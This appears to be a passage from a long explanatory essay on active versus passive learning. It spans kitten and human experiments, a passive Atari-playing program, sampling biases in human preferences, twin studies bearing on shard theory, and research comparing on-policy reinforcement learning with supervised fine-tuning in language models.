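Held also studied people who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They adapted if they walked around, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, whether an experimenter pushed it or they controlled it themselves. So deciding where to go wasn't enough, and Held concluded that people have to see the results of the movement they are trying to correct.

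Other researchers often failed to replicate Held's results. Some found that people adapted equally well when someone else moved them, and the kitten experiment was especially hard to repeat. In 1988, Walk and colleagues showed toy cars racing around a track to kittens that couldn't walk. These kittens learned to judge depth, as did others that could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that had the same amount of light but less to interest them didn't learn this.

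Walk and colleagues concluded that attention mattered and walking did not. Attention could also explain the results from the experiment with one eye at a time, if kittens paid less attention while passengers. But a kitten that follows a toy car with its eyes is still choosing where to look, so even these kittens weren't fully passive.

### People who design their own examples

*Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) compared all three kinds of learner in people, and *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* (MacDonald and Frank, 2016) repeated the experiment online. Participants had to learn which of two television channels each antenna received. The antennas varied in size and angle, and in the easier version only one of these mattered. For example, all antennas above a certain size might receive channel 2. Some people designed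 antennas with a mouse and then saw which channel each one received, while others saw random antennas.

Choosing can make learning much faster here. Suppose you know that only size matters, that sizes run from 0 to 600, and that the cutoff could be anywhere in between. If you test 300, the answer rules out half the range. You can then test the middle of what remains:

range left after *n* well-chosen tests = 600 / 2ⁿ

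average range left after *n* random examples = 600 × 2 / (*n* + 2)

Ten well-chosen tests narrow the cutoff to a range of 0.6, while ten random examples leave an average range of 100. You would need about 1,200 random examples to get the average down to 1.

Information gain is the expected drop in uncertainty from a test. A test in the middle of the remaining range gains 1 bit. A test that splits the range into a quarter and three quarters gains 0.81 bits on average, and one outside the range gains nothing. *Active Learning*, an encyclopedia entry (Ruggeri, 2026), describes how psychologists use such measures to judge how efficiently people explore.

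But a yoked learner with perfect memory and logic would gain just as much from watching. Information gain therefore explains why chosen examples can be better than random ones, but not why choosing them would be better than seeing someone else's choices. Markant and Gureckis propose that people collect data to test their own current hypothesis. Suppose Anna thinks the cutoff is about 300, so she tests 310 and gets channel 2. Ben, who is watching, thinks the cutoff is about 150. He already expected channel 2 at 310, so the result gives him no reason to reconsider.

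In MacDonald and Frank's first experiment, with 52 people, those who designed their own antennas were 0.73 standard deviations more accurate than those who saw random ones, compared with 0.47 in the original study. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who chose did better than about 77 percent of those who saw random antennas, or 68 percent in the original. In the second experiment, yoked learners also did worse than the people whose choices they saw.

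The advantage depended on starting with roughly the right idea. In a harder version, the channel depended on a combination of size and angle. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues report in *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world* that many people in the original study wrongly assumed only one of the two mattered and varied only that one. They were less accurate than people who had seen random antennas. MacDonald and Frank did find an advantage for choosing in the harder version, though a smaller one. The results may differ partly because their participants completed only two rounds of training and testing, compared with eight in the original.

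People's usual ways of choosing can also mislead them. In *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, Chari and Pattanaik (2026) describe a human-like strategy of testing examples that should fit one's current best guess. Someone who thinks a rule allows only even numbers might try 8, 20 and 46. If the rule allows every whole number, all three will fit, and the person will grow more confident in the wrong answer. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*, found that people tend to test whatever they can't predict. This often works well, but it is less efficient when some sources are unreliable, because a random result, such as a coin toss, is hard to predict but teaches the learner little.

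MacDonald and Frank also tested whether learning passively first helps. People who saw random antennas before designing their own improved more, and designed more informative antennas, than people who designed first. Language models likewise train on other people's text before they train on their own answers.

Choice can also reveal things that rarely happen by themselves. Bramley and colleagues had people work out the masses of simulated pucks sliding around a table, or whether the pucks attracted or repelled each other. In an earlier study they cite, people who only watched recognised attraction 82 percent of the time but repulsion only 53 percent. Pucks that repel each other seldom stay close for long, so viewers see little evidence of the force. In Bramley and colleagues' own experiments, people who could drag the pucks, and so bring them together on purpose, were more accurate than those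 who watched the pucks move on their own. They were more accurate than yoked viewers, who watched another person's experiments, only in some conditions, so people could get much of the benefit from watching a good experiment.

### An Atari player and its passive twin

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) adapted the kitten experiment, using two programs that learned to play Atari video games. Both were deep Q-networks, which estimate how much reward each possible move will bring and usually choose the move with the highest estimate. The active program played the game. The passive one trained on the same stored moments and rewards, in the same order, but its own choices never affected the data. The two had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights.

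After training on 200 million steps of play, the passive program generally played much worse than its twin across a set of 57 games. The researchers found the same gap in simpler control tasks. Halfway through training, the two programs rated different moves highest in more than 75 percent of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive program greatly overestimated the value of some moves, and the error grew during training.

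The researchers then changed one part of the experiment at a time to find the cause:

| Change | Effect on the passive program |
|---|---|
| It learns from the active program's estimates of future reward instead of its own | The gap shrinks slightly |
| The active program makes more random moves | It does better relative to its twin |
| The game sometimes ignores a move and repeats the last one | Little difference |
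| It can draw on a longer record of play | It falls behind more slowly |
| It trains more often on the same data | It does worse |
| It shares all but the last layer of its network with its twin | It plays about as well as its twin |
| 10 to 20 percent of its data come from its own play | The gap shrinks a lot |
| Half of its data come from its own play | The gap disappears |

Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the main problem was missing data combined with bad estimates of what was missing. At some point in a game, for example, moving left might be worth 10 points and moving right 2. The active program has learned this and nearly always goes left. If it makes one random move in 100, divided evenly among four possible moves, it goes right about once in 400 visits. The passive program therefore has little evidence about going right, and its network might estimate that move's value at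 12 points.

When the passive program plays, it goes right and does badly. If it could learn from that game, its estimate for going right would soon fall below 10 and it would switch to going left. Instead, it keeps training on games in which its twin went left. The active program can make the same kind of bad guess, but when it acts on the guess, it gets data that correct the error.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a program until it played well and then made a copy. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the original's games. Although this data came from a player that was at first identical to the copy, the copy's play quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games. Its play also collapsed when it learned only to predict the total rewards that had followed each move. Its predictions became accurate for the moves in the data, but it made large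 mistakes about moves that rarely appeared there.

These results help separate the effect of shuffling experience from the effect of having no influence over it. Both programs learned from shuffled data, as deep Q-networks normally do, but the active one still learned to play well, so shuffling did little harm in this setting. Losing influence over the data was much more harmful.

They also differ from the urn model, in which a yoked child ends up with the same preference as the child whose choices she copied. The passive program received every reward its twin did but behaved differently. Some of the twins' disagreements may have been harmless, since many moves in a game like Pong make no difference. The low scores are stronger evidence that the same rewards led to different dispositions.

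The passive program had to estimate the value of moves its twin seldom made. Pretraining doesn't have quite the same problem, because a language model learns which word the writer chose and doesn't need to estimate how well other words would have worked. But mistakes can compound when a model learns by copying, as discussed earlier. The Atari result applies more directly to models that learn from recorded actions and rewards, a method sometimes proposed as a cheaper substitute for on-policy training.

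The amount and variety of data also matter. Ostrovski and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues, in which programs learned well from recordings. Those programs had the full record of 200 million steps, while the passive twin normally drew on only the latest million. In Ostrovski and colleagues' tests, a longer record mostly delayed the problem. Still, a large collection that includes many players' mistakes would leave fewer gaps than one expert's games. Web text is closer to such a collection.

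### Do children choose informative data?

If well-chosen tests can replace more than a thousand random examples, choice might explain why children learn to talk from far less language than a model needs. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern accepts that active learning could, in theory, account for the whole gap, but he writes that the data children choose "doesn't appear all that amazing". For example, children watch the same YouTube video hundreds of times, and when they explore a computer game, they seem to act largely at random. He thinks an adult would learn much faster by planning what to try.

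Gwern's examples are casual observations, and a child may notice something new the tenth time she watches a video. Some research also suggests that children choose their experience well. Ruggeri cites studies in which infants paid most attention to sequences that were neither too simple nor too complex, preschoolers searched for longer when there was more to find out, and control over exploration improved toddlers' memory. Liquin and Gopnik describe both children and adults as proficient explorers. Children's choices are therefore probably better than random, but these studies don't show that the choices are good enough to make up for a thousandfold difference in data.

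The data a child receives also depends partly on her body. Dupoux and colleagues mention the idea that newborns' blurry vision and limited range of movement act as a kind of curriculum by making the world simpler at first.

A toddler's long runs of play with a few objects may not be ideal training for a neural network. Wang and colleagues found that image classifiers learned badly when shown one category at a time. They also tested how many different objects a network needs, using video from cameras worn by people handling objects. Each network saw 1,080 pictures of each category, taken from as few as two objects (540 pictures of each) or as many as twelve (90 of each). The results were erratic at first, but after about 1,500 updates the networks that had seen more objects made fewer errors on ordinary photographs.

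Batches with exactly the same number of pictures from every category worked best, slightly better than random ones, even though a toddler's day is unlike that. But researchers, not infants, made the videos, and the network had already trained on other images. Wang and colleagues also left sequences closer to infants' experience for future work. Their results therefore can't show whether a child's own sequence would help a network whose learning was more like a child's.

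How many examples a child needs is a separate question from what she comes to value. Watching a favourite video for the hundredth time may teach her very little about the world, but if she still enjoys it, shard theory predicts that the reward will make her more likely to ask for it again.

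## Does self-chosen experience shape human preferences?

People's choices affect what they learn about their own tastes as well as about the world. Someone who eats one bad oyster may never try another, and so never find out whether they would have liked it. If early accidents steer such choices for long enough, two people with the same inborn rewards could end up with different values, as shard theory implies.

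### Bad impressions that nobody corrects

In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, Denrell (2005) started from the observation that people tend to keep seeing someone they like and avoid someone they don't. They therefore get the evidence they need to correct a mistaken good impression, but not a mistaken bad one. Researchers call this the hot stove effect.

A later paper, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), gives a worked example. Suppose a visit to a certain café is worth 0 points to you on average, though some visits are better than others. You go twice. If you enjoyed those visits, you go ten more times, and if you didn't, you go only once more. Later visits will be worth 0 on average, so your overall impression should come out at about:

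first two visits averaged +1, ten more visits: (2 × 1 + 10 × 0) / 12 = 0.17

first two visits averaged −1, one more visit: (2 × (−1) + 1 × 0) / 3 = −0.67

first two visits averaged −1, ten more visits: (2 × (−1) + 10 × 0) / 12 = −0.17

If you never went back after the bad start, your impression would stay at −1. If everyone went ten more times whatever happened, the small errors in each direction would cancel out. But when people go back less after a bad start, they underrate the café by 0.14 points on average, and about 59 percent of them think it is worse than it is. (These two figures assume that the quality of visits follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.)

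The example involves no prejudice or faulty reasoning, because each customer averages their own visits. Denrell notes that the bias disappears as people gather more samples, so bad early visits have a lasting effect only if they keep a customer away.

Other people often prevent this. *Hot Stove Effect*, a web page summarising this research, points out that people also encounter what their friends do and what their bosses tell them to do. You may avoid a stranger who seemed rude, but you'll see a rude colleague again and may find out that he was having a bad day. Denrell argues that this could explain why people think better of those who live or work near them, and worse of groups they seldom meet.

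People's tendency to rely on small samples can also make them misjudge things they learn about by experience. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* reports that in one earlier set of data, this tendency seemed to matter more than the hot stove effect.

### A game about beans

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) tested the sampling argument in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* with a computer game called BeanFest. Players had to survive in a world that contained only beans, which differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating some kinds gave players 10 units of energy, and eating others took 10 away. Players also lost one unit every turn, so they couldn't survive by refusing every bean. They learned what a bean did only by eating it.

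In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and then judged beans as good or bad. They correctly classified 77 percent of the bad beans but only 61 percent of the good ones. Students who mistook a bad bean for a good one soon discovered the mistake by eating it, but those who mistook a good bean for a bad one avoided it and so didn't find out they were wrong.

Another possible explanation is that people pay more attention to losses. To check this, the researchers ran a version in which half the players still chose which beans to accept but also learned what the beans they avoided would have done. In this group, the difference between good and bad beans disappeared, while it remained large among players who saw results only for the beans they accepted. This is strong evidence that missing information caused the difference, since a general tendency to dwell on losses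 should have affected both groups.

In another version, players either gained 10 points for a good bean and lost 2 for a bad one, or gained 2 and lost 10. They accepted 73 percent of beans when a bad one lost them 2 points and 63 percent when it lost them 10. Players who tried more beans showed a smaller gap between what they learned about good beans and what they learned about bad ones.

The last experiment is the closest analogue of a lasting prejudice. The researchers gave each of 75 students written advice, supposedly from an earlier player, that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. The advice was true for some players and false for others. Those who wrongly believed the beans were good tried them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as much as players who had been correctly warned. Those who wrongly believed the beans were bad mostly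 avoided them for all 15 encounters, and at the end still judged them much less accurately than any other group did.

Avoidance caused only part of the players' negativity. When they judged new beans that looked equally similar to good and bad ones, they tended to call them bad, even if they had received full information throughout. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people give more weight to a resemblance to something bad than to a resemblance to something good.

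BeanFest shows that choices can preserve an attitude, but the attitude is close to a factual belief. A player who thinks a good bean is bad is wrong about its effect on the score, and showing them that effect would correct the mistake. Shard theory makes the stronger claim that rewarded choices change what a person cares about, even if the person has no facts wrong.

### Early favourites

A good early experience can also have a lasting effect if it keeps someone from trying the alternatives. *Biased Preferences through Exploitation* (2023) argues that this happens most easily when rewards are frequent, because people see little reason to leave an option that keeps rewarding them. Someone who likes the first restaurant they try in a new town may eat there for years without learning that the one next door is just as good.

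*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from 2020 that created such a favourite. People drew coloured balls from two bags with identical contents, where one colour won points and the other lost them. At first they saw many more draws from one bag than from the other, which tends to make people associate that bag with the more common outcome. They then chose freely. When 75 percent of draws won points, they kept favouring the same bag to the end, but when only 25 percent did, they sampled both bags more evenly and corrected their mistake.

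Vanlooy and colleagues tested winning separately from avoiding something bad. In one version, draws brought either a gain or nothing, and in the other, either something unpleasant or nothing. The early bias lasted in the unpleasant version, both in people's choices and in their estimates of the odds. It did not last in the version with gains, which had 300 participants. That version is more like the baby's juice, so its result is some evidence against the idea that pleasant accidents easily turn into lasting preferences.

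Reward may not be necessary. *On the role of exploitation and exploration strategies* reports that an early preference of this kind survived a period in which people could sample both options freely with nothing at stake. The preference shrank a little, but people still favoured the same option when rewards began.

### Do people come to like what they chose?

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate the items again. The second time, they rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. Sharot (2010) notes that researchers have replicated this result many times. The usual explanation is that people feel uneasy about what they gave up, and reduce the unease by thinking less of it.

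Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the method could produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating is only a rough measure of how much someone likes a thing, and a choice reveals more about it. Suppose Maria rates two mugs 6 out of 10, but her real liking for each is equally likely to be 5 or 7. She then picks the one she really likes more:

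| Real liking for the two mugs | Probability | Chosen mug | Rejected mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1/4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 7, in either order | 1/2 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 and 7 | 1/4 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 5.5 |

If Maria's new ratings match her real liking, the chosen mug appears to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point, even though she likes each mug exactly as much as she did before she chose.

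Researchers can avoid the problem by making sure the choice can't reflect what people already liked. In a blind choice, people believe they are choosing between two options but can't see which is which. In Sharot's study, people later gave higher ratings to holiday destinations they believed they had picked blindly, but not to ones a computer had picked for them. The people in the computer condition were much like yoked learners, so the comparison suggests choosing itself made a difference.

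Johansson (2013) reports an experiment on choice blindness, in which researchers secretly switch someone's choice and the person often fails to notice. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes led them to believe they had picked the other one. When they chose again later, they tended to favour the face they had originally rejected. Their initial preference can't explain this, because it was for the other face.

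In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi also dispute the mathematics behind the objection. They argue that Chen and Risen's proof is wrong as it stands, although its conclusion can hold under narrower conditions. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014), another response to the objection, takes the middle position stated in its title. Brehm's original method probably exaggerated the effect, but better designs still find an effect.

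These experiments give shard theory only partial support. They show that choosing can change what people prefer, apart from any information the choice provides. But the participants in the blind-choice study didn't go on the holidays they had picked, so no enjoyable trip could have strengthened their preference. The cause may be a wish to feel consistent rather than a reward that reinforced the choice. Liking one face or destination slightly more is also very different from having a value that guides someone's life.

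### Identical mice in one enclosure

If chance and choice can make individuals become different from one another, this should happen even when they have the same genes and live in the same place. In *Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice* (2013), Freund and colleagues tested this by putting 40 mice from one inbred strain into one large enclosure with many levels and objects, and tracking each mouse with a radio tag for about three months.

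The researchers measured how widely each mouse roamed. A mouse that stayed in one spot would score zero, and one that divided its time equally among all parts of the enclosure would get the maximum. Over the three months, the mice's scores grew further apart. Mice that had roamed more widely tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus.

The result is consistent with a loop in which a mouse that happens to explore a little more has experiences that make it explore more still, but the experiment doesn't prove that this happens. Exploring might promote new neurons, new neurons might encourage exploring, or something else might affect both, such as nutrition in the womb or rank in the group. The study had no yoked mice, so it can't separate the effect of choosing where to go from the effect of having been there. Roaming is also a habit rather than a value, though one could say the same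 of the baby's first reach for juice.

### The evidence from twins

Studies of human twins give the strongest reason to doubt that accidents of experience shape people's values very much. Identical twins have nearly all their genes in common, while fraternal twins have on average half of those that vary between people. Researchers compare how similar the two kinds of twins are. In its simplest form, the calculation divides the differences between people into three parts:

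genes = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

shared upbringing = correlation between identical twins − genes

everything else = 1 − correlation between identical twins

Suppose the correlation for some political attitude is 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. Genes then account for 40 percent of the differences in that attitude, shared upbringing for 5 percent, and everything else for 55 percent. The 40 percent figure is called heritability. It applies to a particular population at a particular time, and it doesn't mean that 40 percent of any one person's attitude comes from their genes.

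The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has used findings on heritability to criticise shard theory. He cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which heritability averaged 49 percent and growing up in the same family typically made little difference. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40 percent, and lists studies that found genetic influence on other traits, including moral intuitions, religiosity and food preferences. In his view, these findings contradict Pope and Turner's assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out random.

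Miller adds that genes often matter more as people get older. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. If people built their values mainly from experience, he argues, genes should matter less as experience accumulates. But intelligence isn't a value, and one of the reviews he cites, covering more than 21,000 pairs of siblings, found that the heritability of personality falls slightly with age.

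Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Like Pope and Turner, he thinks people learn what to do from reward. But he argues that this learning never stops, so adults' behaviour keeps adjusting to their inborn drives, and the effects of early experience fade. Suppose a girl practises the piano every day because her parents praise her for playing. The praise stops when she leaves home. If she enjoys playing, she will probably continue, and if she doesn't, she will gradually turn to other activities. Twenty years later, whether she plays will depend more on her own tastes than on her parents' praise.

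This explains why shared upbringing has so little lasting effect, and it is consistent with the idea that reward shapes behaviour. It is also a harder problem for shard theory than Miller's objection. If lifelong reward learning pulls people back towards what their own drives favour, how they first got there may not matter much.

### Genes that work through choices

The twin studies show how much of the difference between people is associated with genetic differences, but not how genes have their effect. Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney proposed in 1983 that genes work partly by influencing which experiences people have. They described three ways this can happen. Parents who love books pass on their genes and fill the house with books. A cheerful baby gets more smiles from strangers than a fretful one. And as children gain independence, they increasingly look for surroundings that suit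 them, which Scarr and McCartney called niche-picking.

For example, a boy with a slight inborn dislike of noise may spend breaks in the school library, get better at reading, enjoy it more and choose quieter friends. His identical twin would probably make similar choices, even in another school. A twin study would attribute the similarity to genes, although it developed through years of rewarded, self-chosen experience. This niche-picking could also explain why some traits become more heritable with age, since adults have more freedom than children to choose their surroundings.

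If this is right, self-selection can play a large part even when heritability is high. But the kind of self-selection that Scarr and McCartney describe tends to make identical twins alike. In the urn, both activities are equally enjoyable, so choice amplifies chance differences and identical children develop different preferences. When one activity suits a child better, choice can amplify that inborn difference instead, and two children with the same genes will tend to develop the same preferences even if their experiences differ.

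Turner answered the evidence on heritability differently. He wrote that mathematical ability is heritable too, but he doubted that the genome hard-codes mathematics, which our ancestors had little use for. Genes could instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons first connect. He expected similar explanations for heritable biases. For instance, a gene that made praise more rewarding could make someone more conformist without specifying what their society approves of.

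Turner's answer is a suggestion rather than a finding, but it shows that heritable values don't refute shard theory. It also makes the theory harder to test, because genes that set rewards and learning speeds could produce almost any level of heritability. Miller's evidence does count against a version of the theory in which people start out nearly alike and experience creates most of the differences between them.

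Early experience could also persist in how people divide up their options, which Byrnes's argument doesn't cover. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she eats meat and dairy together, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself which of the two to have. Someone who asked "spicy or not?" might end up with a different meal. Aronowitz argues that Masha's old values survive in this way of dividing her options and still influence what she does. The example is invented, but it suggests that people's behaviour might not fully adjust to their current tastes if they only compare the options that come to mind.

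### How long an early accident should last

The two sides predict different amounts of path dependence. If values build on themselves as strongly as preferences do in the urn, identical twins should often have very different values, because different things happen to them early in life. A chance event in childhood, such as getting an inspiring teacher, should also have a visible effect decades later, even after circumstances have changed. If Byrnes is right, the effect of such an event should shrink once the person is free to choose, and differences between identical twins should depend more on their present lives than on their early ones.

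The twin evidence rules out the most extreme versions of both views. Identical twins are much too alike for accidents to decide most of what people value, but they still differ considerably. In the example above, 55 percent of the differences fell under "everything else". That category could include self-reinforcing accidents, but it also includes measurement errors, random events in brain development and recent events in each twin's life. Twin studies that measure people only once can't tell these apart.

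The small effect of shared upbringing supports Byrnes most clearly when parents choose the experience, as with the piano lessons. It is weaker evidence about accidents that a child builds on through her own choices, because those usually happen to only one twin.

The sampling experiments suggest that Byrnes's argument should hold only when a person keeps trying the alternatives, because otherwise reward can't correct the preference. Among the BeanFest players for whom the round beans were good, those who ate them more often judged them more accurately at the end, with a correlation of 0.89. An adult who gave up the piano at ten after one humiliating recital and never played again has had no further rewards from playing that could change the preference.

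## What on-policy training does to language models' abilities and dispositions

Developers choose the problems a language model trains on, and they can also change who writes the answers it learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, usually written by people or another model, whereas in on-policy reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers. Researchers can give copies of one model the same problems and vary only the source of the answers, which they can't do with children.

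### Learning a new task without losing old ones

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught a language model with 3 billion weights to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO. Settings such as the learning rate affect how much a model forgets, so the researchers trained dozens of copies with different settings and compared each method's best results. They measured forgetting in the language models with tests of skills unrelated to the training, such as common sense, general knowledge and coding.

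With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tests barely changed as the models improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but the models lost some of their old abilities. The loss was worst when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with large losses in other abilities.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a much larger Llama model. The table shows the results for the Llama model with 8 billion weights, in percentage points. The losses are averages over tasks the model didn't train on, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

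| New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The tests of old abilities included two on safety, so the losses may involve dispositions as well as skills. The researchers also compared the model's answers to ordinary requests with GPT-4's. The model won 41.6 percent of these comparisons before training, 42.0 percent after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, and none after fine-tuning on the same puzzles.

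### How far the model moves

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that would predict how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. The best predictor was the distance between the model's answers before and after training, measured on the new task alone. They used a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

distance = sum over all answers of: old probability × log(old probability / new probability)

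Suppose a model solves a type of problem with algebra 80 percent of the time and with a diagram 20 percent of the time, and both methods work. If training shifts the split to 90 and 10 percent, the distance is 0.06 bits. If training reverses it to 10 and 90 percent, the distance is 1.97 bits, although the model may solve just as many problems.

To study this in detail, the researchers built a small image network that could recognise handwritten digits and clothes. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so many different ways of answering were equally correct. Distance explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while the amount its weights had changed explained only 34 to 58 percent, depending on the measure. In the language models, distance explained 71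 percent of the variation in forgetting.

The small network also shows why learning from one's own answers keeps a model close to where it started. Suppose that for an even picture, the network says "2" 40 percent of the time, "8" 10 percent of the time and an odd digit otherwise. If someone keeps only its correct answers, 80 percent of them will be "2" and 20 percent "8". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other set of always-correct answers is closer to the original ones, if the distance is measured from new to old:

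keeping the network's own correct answers: 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.1) = 1 bit

always answering "8": 1 × log₂(1 / 0.1) = 3.3 bits

This calculation is behind Pope's formula for high-reward answers. Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency. If the labeler happens to prefer "8", the network has to learn to answer "8", however unlikely it was to give that answer before.

However, a network doesn't have to train on its own answers to forget less. For the small network, the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to its original answers and used those for supervised fine-tuning. It then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning one network on the answers of another that had been through reinforcement learning also worked as well as reinforcement learning. In these cases, the source of the data mattered only because it affected what the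 data contained.

Chen and colleagues found a looser connection between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their small models, methods and tasks. One Llama model moved less when it trained on its own earlier answers than on another model's (39 versus 48 on their scale), but it lost more of its old abilities (34.6 versus 28.9 points). No one knows exactly why a large change on one task damages performance on another.

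Their results are also surprising because many researchers had expected reinforcement learning to concentrate on the new task and abandon the old. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that supervised fine-tuning draws its samples from the target, while reinforcement learning draws them from the model. Chen and colleagues found that learning from its own samples did make the learner abandon the old task in a simulation where it could represent only one cluster of behaviour. When it had separate clusters for old and new tasks, learning from its own samples moved only the new cluster. But if the new task was far enough from anything the learner already did, it forgot the old task even with its own samples.

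### Fresh answers and old ones

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways. The current model writes the answers, wrong answers become less likely, and developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty isn't the main reason for the difference, because Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one, and removing it made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' tests. The two groups tested several methods that separate the other differences:

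| Method | Who writes the answers | Use of correct and wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model or an outside source | Learns from correct ones only | Severe |
| SimPO | Other models | Makes correct ones more likely than wrong ones | Similar to fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on own answers, written once | The starting model | Learns from correct ones only | Severe |
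| Fine-tuning on own answers, renewed for each pass | A recent version of the model | Learns from correct ones only | None to mild |
| Simple reinforcement learning | The current model | Learns from correct ones only | Little |
| GRPO | The current model | Strengthens correct ones and weakens wrong ones | Little |

Learning from wrong answers didn't prevent forgetting, since SimPO uses them but caused more forgetting than simple reinforcement learning, which doesn't. Training on answers from a recent version of the model did help. Reward may still have been necessary for learning the new task, because every method in the table used correctness to select or rank answers. None of the methods let the model choose its own problems.

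In the third row, the small Llama model moved about ten times as far when it trained on the starting model's own correct answers about general knowledge as it did with GRPO. This is puzzling, because by the calculation with the even digits, such answers should be ideal training data. Perhaps training repeatedly on a fixed set of answers makes the model reproduce those particular answers, whereas fresh answers would reflect how the model has changed. Neither group tested this explanation. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then did worse on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

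A model that learns from its own current behaviour tends to keep its existing dispositions, which fits Turner's idea that established values can persist through later training. But the dispositions that survived in these experiments came from pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, and the researchers mostly measured skills.

### A teacher instead of a reward

With on-policy distillation, researchers can study self-produced answers without rewarding results. A smaller student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model grades each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to a chess coach who marks every move in the student's own game. Reinforcement learning is like telling the student only whether she won, and supervised fine-tuning is like having her watch a grandmaster play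 positions she never reaches.

In simplified form, the grade is:

grade for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

A token to which the student gave a 50 percent chance gets a grade of −3.3 bits if the teacher would have given it 5 percent, and +0.8 bits if the teacher would have given it 90 percent. Training uses these grades the way reinforcement learning uses advantages, but they measure agreement with the teacher, so nobody has to check whether the final answer is right.

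In one example, a student model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, but the ice cubes melt, so the correct answer is zero. The teacher model penalizes the words where the student starts to go wrong but not the final answer, which is predictable from the words before it. This assigns credit much more finely than GRPO does.

The company cites results from the developers of Qwen3. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0 to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours. A model can therefore improve quickly by training on its own answers, without any reward for results, as long as a better model is available to grade them. DAgger, which inspired this method, also needs an expert.

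The success of on-policy distillation also depends on the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that, even when the teacher has a higher test score, the two models need compatible ways of thinking and the teacher must offer abilities beyond what the student has already met in training.

Thinking Machines Lab also tried using a model's own text only to preserve its existing behaviour. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, but training on new knowledge can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. To limit this damage, the researchers mixed answers to ordinary chat requests into the training data. The model's own answers preserved its chat abilities better than answers from a larger model in the same family. The comparison used no reward, and the larger model presumably wrote better answers, so the model's own answers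 probably worked better because it had produced them itself.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. One test is to let the model try each problem many times, both before and after training. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, then:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

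Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 percent to 50 percent. That is a large improvement if the model gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts the original model would already have solved the problem 92 percent of the time. It had the ability but rarely showed it. Now suppose the same training cuts the success rate on another problem from 1 percent to 0.001 percent. The chance of solving that problem in 256 attempts falls from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. A model could therefore improve on average and still lose access to some solutions. Lochab and colleagues reduce this kind of loss by changing GRPO to reward rarer correct answers more.

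The theory in *RL's Razor* favours the view that reward mainly selects among outputs the model can already produce. Thinking Machines Lab similarly says of distillation that supervised fine-tuning can introduce material the model would never have produced, while methods that learn from the model's own samples work within what it can already produce. For example, a model that has never seen a company's documents can't discover their contents by being graded on its guesses.

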